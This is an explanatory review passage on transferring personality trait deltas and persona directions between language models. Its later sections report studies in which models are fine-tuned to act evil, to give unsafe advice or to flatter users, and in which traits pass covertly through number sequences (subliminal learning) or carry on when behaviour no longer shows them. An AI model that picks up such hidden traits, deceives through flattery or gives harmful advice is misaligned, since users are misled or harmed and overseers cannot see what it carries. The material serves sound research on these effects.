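BiCo recovered 54% of the gain from direct fine-tuning on all the data, and Theseus recovered 34%. This comparison leaves out fine-tuning on only a few images. With 100 images per task on the same eight tasks, Kawamoto and colleagues' fine-tuned model gained 21 points and BiCo gained 19, although the comparison is rough because the encoders were different. Son and colleagues do compare BiCo with fine-tuning on the same few images, and BiCo scores 7 to 11 points higher, but they fine-tune for only one training step.

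Both rotation methods can also transfer deltas between models with different numbers of layers. The Theseus paper stretched a 12-layer encoder to 24 layers by inserting averages of neighbouring layers. The stretched model was almost useless on its own, with an accuracy of 8.5%, but its deltas still raised a larger 24-layer encoder from 73.6% to 80.2%. BiCo leaves the source model unchanged and pairs each target layer with the source layer at the same relative depth. It raised the same type of encoder from 73.0% to 83.2%. The 73.0% is the average of the eight scores without a delta; the paper prints 70.3%, which doesn't match those scores. Under BiCo's pairing rule, each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers would supply the delta for two or three of the 70B model's 80 layers.

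### From image models to Llama and Mistral

None of the five papers tests a personality trait or a value, and none uses a chat model such as Llama, Mistral or Qwen. GradFix, Theseus and BiCo include tests on T5, and only TransFusion includes one on CLIP's text encoder.

The closest test to moving a trait from a small model to a large one went the other way, from T5-3B to T5-Large, which has about 0.8 billion weights. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues moved deltas for five tasks of the same kind as before and kept the source model's classifier. Theseus raised average accuracy from 42.4% to 58.8%, about a third of the way to the fine-tuned model's 91.1%. Son and colleagues instead trained a new classifier for each encoder. With 50 examples, BiCo raised the average from 54.7% to 67.0%, and Theseus raised it to 60.6%. With 200 examples, BiCo raised it from 71.1% to 76.1% and Theseus to 74.8%,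 which narrowed the gap between the methods from 6.4 points to 1.3.

These two T5 models are easier to align than you might expect from their sizes, because both have 24 encoder layers and a width of 1,024. The larger one differs only in having more attention heads, larger heads and wider feed-forward layers. Going from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B would also change the width and depth.

Only one of the tests required a model to write text. In it, Theseus moved a summarisation delta from Flan-T5 to T5 v1.1 and raised the score for overlap with human summaries from 0.105 to 0.144, compared with 0.282 for direct fine-tuning. The paper doesn't report plain addition for this test, which is a serious omission because one model descends from the other, so plain addition might have done as well.

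Models from different families also divide text into tokens differently. This is a problem for Theseus and BiCo, which have to pair each row of one model's record with a row of the other's. The two T5 models share a vocabulary, so their tokens line up, but Mistral and Llama 3 may split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. When image encoders have this problem, the researchers resize the grid of image patches, but a sentence has no such grid. One could pair only the positions where both models finish a word. Son and colleagues list different ways of splitting text among the cases that may need a more general method. Tokens are easier to match between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B than between Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, even though only the second pair has layers of the same shape.

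The choice of examples would also matter. When Son and colleagues took all 100 images from a single class, BiCo's average fell from 76.5% to 66.0%. The *BIG5-CHAT* dialogues are the obvious examples for a trait, but they are all small talk, and rotations based on them might fit other kinds of text poorly. Theseus could use any text, but BiCo and GradFix need replies that show the trait, and anyone with enough of those could also train the target model on them.

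### Training the trait again

Sun and colleagues took this simpler route with a second family. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same *BIG5-CHAT* dialogues they had used for Llama, with half the batch size and twice the learning rate, and subtracted Qwen's original weights from the result. This gave them ten new deltas that fit Qwen by construction, instead of Llama deltas they would have had to transfer.

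With one trait set at a time, Qwen's scores followed the coefficient much as Llama's had. Setting all five traits at once was a harder test. The table gives the average correlation between each trait's intended strength and its measured BFI score.

| How the traits were set | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the deltas | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Adding them after DaRE | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| TIES | 0.58 | 0.31 |
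| TIES after DaRE | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Describing the traits in the prompt | 0.83 | 0.88 |

Retraining preserved most of the control, but not every setting carried over. TIES alone worked about as well as plain addition in Llama but much worse in Qwen. Results for individual traits also differed. With DaRE, the correlation for neuroticism was 0.56 in Llama and 0.72 in Qwen, while for conscientiousness it was 0.77 in Llama and 0.57 in Qwen. A developer who retrains a trait for a new family should therefore choose the merging method and coefficients again.

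Retraining is a strong option when the dialogues are available. It took under an hour per personality on Llama and should take about as long on a model of Qwen's size. It also works when the two models differ in vocabulary, width or depth. Retraining is less attractive for a model with 70 billion weights, and it is impossible if a delta has been published but the training text is private. Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait from seemingly unrelated text, doesn't help here because it requires the two models to share a base.

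An aligned delta could also shorten the retraining. Image models that started from a delta transferred with Theseus took 50 training steps to reach the accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning reached in 150. Someone with a small budget and a 70-billion-parameter target model might combine alignment and retraining, though nobody appears to have tried this with a personality delta.

### Moving a persona direction with a learned map

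A persona direction is easier to move than a delta because it is a single list of numbers, one for each dimension of a model's activations. To carry it to another model, we run both models on the same text, record their activations at one layer each, and fit a map *R* that turns the first model's activations into the second's as closely as possible. If *s* is the direction in the first model, the direction in the second is *sR*. This takes only one map, while a full delta for Llama 3.1 8B covers 224 matrices in its layers, and each needs an alignment on both sides. The direction can also be moved between models of different widths and depths, as long as we choose a suitable layer in each.

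The experiments with Theseus suggest that such a map should be restricted to rotations. When Rinaldi and colleagues moved deltas using only 64 images, rotations gave 63.3% accuracy, while unrestricted maps, chosen only to minimize error on the recorded activations, gave 4.5%. In directions where the recorded activations vary little, an unrestricted map can stretch a delta enormously without increasing that error. We can reset the length of a persona direction afterwards, but the same flaw could leave it pointing the wrong way.

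There is some evidence that a good map exists, at least for images. On images not used to fit its rotations, Theseus raised the similarity between the two models' activations to about four times its original value. Theseus also cites work from 2023 on translating between different models' internal representations. But a high average similarity doesn't guarantee that a particular trait survives. Most of the variation in activations concerns the subject of the text, and a map could match that well while losing the difference between a warm answer and a cold one. Yoo and colleagues found that the direction separating Qwen's usual persona from a played role differs between languages even within one model, so we should expect at least some loss between two models.

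Instead of learning a map, we can compute the direction from the second model's own answers, as Perin and colleagues did in Llama and Qwen. This takes a few hundred prompts, and the resulting direction is already in the second model's coordinates. A map would be more useful for a base model that can't follow a prompt to show or avoid a trait, or for a direction that took a lot of work to find.

If a mapped direction works in Mistral, Perin and colleagues' weight edit could then make its effect permanent by writing the direction into Mistral's matrices. This would change Mistral's weights without transferring a delta between families. A fair test would compare the resulting BFI scores with those from a direction computed in Mistral itself and from a random direction of the same length.

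## What descendants inherit of a trait, evidence from 2025 and 2026

A trait delta might work in a descendant for either of two reasons. The delta might store the trait, so that adding it installs something new. Or the parent might already represent the trait, and the delta only strengthens it. In that case, descendants would respond because they inherited the representation and further training left most of it intact.

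If the storage explanation is right, a delta can give a descendant a trait that the parent could never show. Under the amplification explanation, such a delta should fail, and other deltas should work only to the extent that the descendant has kept what they amplify. A real delta could do some of both, as when a delta for extraversion amplifies the parent's representation of an outgoing person and also stores the chatty style of the training dialogues.

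Sun and colleagues favour amplification. The simplest argument for it is that their parent model can act out all five traits when prompted, so it must represent them somehow. But training on personality dialogues may not use the same representation.

### Prompted and trained models compared

Sun and colleagues gave two models the same text and computed the cosine similarity of their hidden states at every layer. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that each layer passes on to the next.

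On BFI questions, the parent and the trait-trained models became steadily less similar in deeper layers, especially after layer 16 of 32. When the team prompted the parent to have the trait, its similarity to the trained model stayed above 0.90 in every layer. On GSM8K mathematics problems, the unprompted parent and the trained models hardly differed.

Prompting changes no weights, so whatever it brings out must already be in the parent. If training produces nearly the same hidden states as prompting does, it probably brings out the same thing. But cosine similarity can miss differences in personality, because the hidden states of related models have a lot in common whatever their personality. Suppose two states share a component of 10 and differ only in a trait component, +1 for an extravert and −1 for an introvert. The cosine similarity of (10, 1) and (10, −1) is 99/101, or 0.98, even though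 the traits are opposite.

A mismatched pair, such as a model trained for high extraversion and the parent prompted to be introverted, would provide the missing control, but the paper's main results don't include one. Subtracting the parent's unprompted state first would also help. In the example, this leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1.

A more mundane reason for late layers to match is that they are close to the output, where two models that give similar answers need similar hidden states, however they arrived at those answers. Late layers would therefore also match if the delta stored the whole trait.

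The mathematics result suggests that the deltas act mainly on text where personality matters, but a change can matter for mathematics even when the similarity is near 1. Perin and colleagues made an evil delta for the same parent, and it lowered the parent's GSM8K score by 17 points. The similarity comparisons involve only the parent and its trait-trained copies. Repeating them in the Korean or Beethoven model would show whether a delta has the same internal effect in a descendant.

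### Persona directions that precede the training

Training can amplify a trait only if the model already represents it. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) looked for such representations by fitting Big Five scores to a model's activations, which gave one direction per trait, with little overlap between directions.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (May 2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues studied how early such directions form, using 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. They looked for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous personas. A model at this stage doesn't follow instructions, so they gave it text to continue. For the evil persona, one passage described a man called Alex who enjoys hurting people and another described a kind Alex. Both then put him in a situation such as finding a neighbour's wallet. A judge model discarded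 continuations that were incoherent or out of character. The persona direction *s* is the average activation over the evil continuations minus the average over the kind ones.

To test a direction, the team added it to the activations *h* at one layer while the model was writing:

*h* + *c* × *m* × *s*/|*s*|.

Here *m* is the average length of the activations in the model that receives the direction. The push is always the same fraction *c* of that length, which makes checkpoints comparable.

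Working directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may form even earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherently. The evil direction reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour direction barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

Directions from these checkpoints also worked in the finished chat model, and those from later checkpoints had stronger effects. Because the chat model descends from the pretrained one, this is good evidence that descendants keep some of the parent's representations. Even the earliest directions had an effect, though their cosine similarity with those from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, so a close match isn't necessary. That is encouraging for transfer between languages, where Yoo and colleagues found similarities to English of 0.378 or more.

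Ai2 trained the OLMo 3 chat model in the same three stages as Tülu 3, first on example answers, then on preferences, and finally with reinforcement learning. The directions for evil and sycophancy lost much of their effect at the preference stage, and reinforcement learning then changed little. The direction for impoliteness had already weakened during training on the example answers, which are polite. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets a persona and later training adjusts how strongly the model expresses it.

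The adjustment depends on the training recipe. In Apertus 8B, a multilingual model, chat training weakened most directions less than it did in OLMo, but evil directions from checkpoints before 13 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the chat version. Nobody appears to have tested whether weight deltas behave the same way. If they do, a delta for an undesirable trait such as low agreeableness should have less effect in a descendant that has had another round of preference training.

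The effects were modest. In the final pretrained model, the main evil direction raised the average evil score from 1.6 to about 14 out of 100. Evil directions extracted from dialogues and stories all worked too, although their cosine similarities with the main direction and with each other were below 0.5. There is evidently no single evil direction, so finding one that works doesn't prove that a trait delta uses it.

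Related models also partly share directions for skills. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve mathematical reasoning when added to a model's activations. With vectors from related models, base models improved between 28% and 74% as much as they did with their own.

Fine-tuning a chat model on bad advice in one field can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether this training needs a representation the model already has. Before any such training, Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same replies twice, once attributed to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and extracted the main directions of difference between the two runs.

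Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is the strongest evidence for amplification, although it comes from one model and one kind of trait. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the intervention may have blocked more than the spread to other subjects.

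### Why activations are indirect evidence about weights

A persona direction adds the same numbers to the activations whatever the text is about, while the effect of a weight delta depends on the text. Adding a delta *t* to a matrix *W* changes its output for an input *x* from *Wx* to *Wx* + *tx*. The shift *tx* could be large for a question about parties and close to zero for an equation.

For a whole network, *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) gives the approximation

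*h*(*x*; *θ* + *t*) − *h*(*x*; *θ*) ≈ *D*(*x*; *θ*) × *t*,

where *θ* stands for the model's weights and *D* for how strongly each activation responds to a small change in each weight. *D* itself depends on *θ*, so one delta produces different shifts in a parent and in its descendant. A Korean model could keep the parent's extraversion direction perfectly and still have changed in such a way that the delta no longer pushes along it. The approximation also holds only for small changes, and a delta multiplied by 1.4 may not be small enough.

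In Nadaf's experiment, removing the persona directions from the activations prevented the misalignment, but removing them from the weight updates barely changed its rate, which was 26.6% with the removal and 26.7% without it. Training could presumably produce the same activations by changing other weights.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) works out when changing activations can replace fine-tuning. For small changes, the two are close to equivalent if the activations are changed at the end of a layer. Shifts trained at that point came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. But those shifts could vary with the input, unlike a persona direction, which is fixed. The paper also shows that each method can produce some functions that the other can't.

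Even when the shift is fixed, extracting it by contrasting two sets of replies may work much less well than training it. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared trained shifts with extracted directions for nine behaviours in 18 models. The trained shifts scored 0.68 on average and the best extracted directions 0.17. The scores were nearly equal for bullet points, but for talking like a pirate the extracted directions did no better than the unchanged model. A model may therefore represent a trait even if researchers can't find a working direction for it.

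### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for instance by prompting it to love cats. They collect its replies to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers, and fine-tune a student model on them. The student often shares the teacher's preference when asked about animals.

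Subliminal learning works best when the teacher and student come from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, copying the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's if both started from the same weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) outlines this theorem.

The core of the argument is short. Let *t* be the teacher's trait delta, and let *J* describe how the shared parent's output on some text responds to small changes in its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the parent's by about *Jt*. A student that starts as the parent and takes one small step to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by

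*η* × *J*ᵀ*Jt*,

where *η* is the step size. The dot product of this change with *t* is *η* × |*Jt*|², which can't be negative.

Suppose *t* is (0.2, −0.1) and the output responds equally to both weights, so that *J* is (1, 1). The teacher's output is 0.1 higher than the parent's, and the student raises both weights by 0.1 × *η*. This moves the second weight away from the teacher's value, but the dot product with *t* is still positive, at 0.01 × *η*.

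The argument applies whatever the text is about. The student's delta points at least slightly towards the teacher's or, in the worst case, is perpendicular to it. If the student starts from different weights, its *J* is different too, and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem doesn't determine how much of the trait the student will acquire.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how the trait prompt shifts the teacher's activations and how fine-tuning shifts the student's. This amounts to subtracting the parent from the comparison, which Sun and colleagues' analysis did not do. The two shifts became closely aligned during training, whereas their similarity stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher. Undoing the student's shift along the direction they shared removed more than half of the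 trait.

They also found that, for four of 16 animals, adding the teacher's direction to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct never made it express the preference, and students didn't pick up those preferences either. Students also learned random directions from their teachers, but showed no recognisable trait. A student can therefore learn a direction without any visible effect if the model doesn't already connect that direction with a behaviour.

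*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies the trait a student model has picked up by comparing the student's weight update with word directions computed from the base model. The update is therefore at least partly readable in terms of representations the base model already had.

### Passing traits between different models

Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between different models by training one on numbers generated by another. Tang and colleagues ran a larger test with small pretrained models and found that traits can pass this way, though weakly. Their controls were students trained on numbers from a teacher with no preferred animal. The table gives the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and how much the animal's probability rose in those students.

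| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia with 160 million and 410 million weights | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

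A shared base therefore helps a lot but is not strictly required. Part of the signal is in how often each number appears, which any student can learn. When a Pythia teacher's numbers were replaced with random draws that kept only these frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained within the same model. Same-model pairs had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from numbers it had written.

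These results don't make it easier to add a delta from one model family to another. Training computes changes for the student's own weights, whereas the entries of an added delta follow the order of another model's units.

Tang and colleagues also varied how far teacher and student had progressed in pretraining, again using the teacher's token probabilities. A teacher from step 2,000 could pass its preference to students from late checkpoints. Late teachers had stronger preferences but passed almost nothing to a student from step 2,000. In Lin and colleagues' experiments with OLMo 2, later checkpoints likewise gained more from the deltas of earlier checkpoints than earlier checkpoints gained from the deltas of later ones. We should expect this asymmetry if the amplification explanation is right, because an early checkpoint may not yet have the representation that the teacher's signal or the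 delta would amplify.

### A trait can be present without being shown

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues passed a liking for owls through ten generations of models (*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, September 2026). They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples that name the owl, had it continue lists of numbers, and kept only replies made of digits and punctuation. They then trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on those numbers, had it write numbers for the next copy, and so on. They ran three such chains.

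At every generation, they used 20 differently worded prompts to ask the model to choose an animal, and counted the replies that mentioned an owl. On the same prompts, they measured how far the model's activations had moved from the original model's, along the direction in which training on owls had moved the teachers' activations. For each chain, they calculated this direction from the other two chains' teachers.

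The teachers mentioned owls in every reply. Their descendants did so in 55.6% of replies after one generation and 21.1% after ten, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 replies. The internal measure fell much less. At layer 24, it was about 75% of the teachers' value after one generation and 57.5% after ten.

The team also tested the models without Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction that had been present during training. Without it, none of the tenth generation's 180 replies mentioned an owl, but the internal measure stayed positive on every prompt. The teachers still mentioned owls at least 75% of the time.

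A positive measure alone is weak evidence, because the activations had also moved along a decoy direction unrelated to owls. Stronger evidence came from adding the tenth generation's own shift to the original model's activations with the system prompt removed. The original model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of its replies, while shifts from two control chains produced no mentions. The trait was therefore present, but it showed only when the shift was amplified to almost the length of the activations themselves.

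Behaviour can fade faster than the internal measure partly because naming an animal is all or nothing. If the model needs a push of 1.5 to name the owl instead of the dolphin, and the push drops from 2.0 to 1.2, it stops naming owls even though 60% of the push remains.

Each generation in the chains passed data, not weights, to the next, and each started from the original Qwen. The chains therefore don't show what happens to a trait when developers keep training the same model, as they do to make a Korean version. They do show that a behavioural score of zero doesn't rule out a trait.

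The same caution applies to trait deltas, because the retained range counts only what a judge can see in the answers. The low-extraversion delta lowered the Korean model's score by only 0.15. The delta may have had little effect inside the model, or it may have had a large effect that the model's habit of friendly answers hid. Measuring activations along the Korean model's own extraversion direction, with and without the delta, would help distinguish the two. Raising the scaling coefficient would also help, because it should bring out a trait that almost shows in the answers, but will mostly damage the text if the delta no longer corresponds to the trait.

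A small change in score can also mean that the model showed the trait all along. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) scored 53 traits in two chat models from 0 to 100, before and after adding persona directions. They call a trait natural if it starts at 70 or more and barely rises. A trait that starts lower is steerable if it rises by at least 10 points and intractable if it barely rises. They also call a trait intractable if they can't find a usable direction for it.

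Nineteen of the traits were general, including the Big Five. In Qwen3-8B, 16 of these were steerable and three natural. In gpt-oss-20b, seven were steerable, seven natural and four intractable, and the team could not use the standard method to extract a direction for the last trait, evil. Some personality directions that worked well in Qwen had little effect in gpt-oss. Two descendants of one parent could differ in the same way if their developers trained them to have different manners, so a delta that fails in one may still work in the other.

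### Which subjects bring a trait out

A model may show a trait on some subjects and hide it on others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon families to give unsafe advice or to flatter the user in one field, then tested them in others. If *p* is the rate of the behaviour in the trained field and *q* the rate in another field, they found that

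Φ⁻¹(*q*) ≈ *α* + *β* × Φ⁻¹(*p*).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With *α* = −0.5 and *β* = 0.6, for example, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe advice on home repairs about 54% of the time. If the medical rate were 50%, the home repair rate would be 31%.

For a given pair of fields, one line fitted all five models fairly well, regardless of learning rate or training length. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were good for flattery (median *R*² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect) and less reliable for unsafe advice (0.67). Flattery spread almost completely, with similar rates in every field.

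Big Five deltas are trained on small talk, so an interview about parties and friends is closer to the training data than a medical descendant's advice to patients. If personality spreads like flattery, the interview will be a good guide to how the model talks to patients, but if it spreads like unsafe advice, the interview will overstate the trait in those conversations. Scoring a sample of medical answers alongside the interview would show which is true of a particular delta.

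The choice of layers also matters. The slope *β* for home repairs was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers on unsafe medical advice, and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Adding persona directions at different depths didn't reproduce this pattern, which is another sign that activations are an imperfect guide to weights. Depth made almost no difference for flattery. Someone who wants to keep a trait within one field could try training only the last layers. Adding the delta to a descendant would then also leave most of its weights unchanged.
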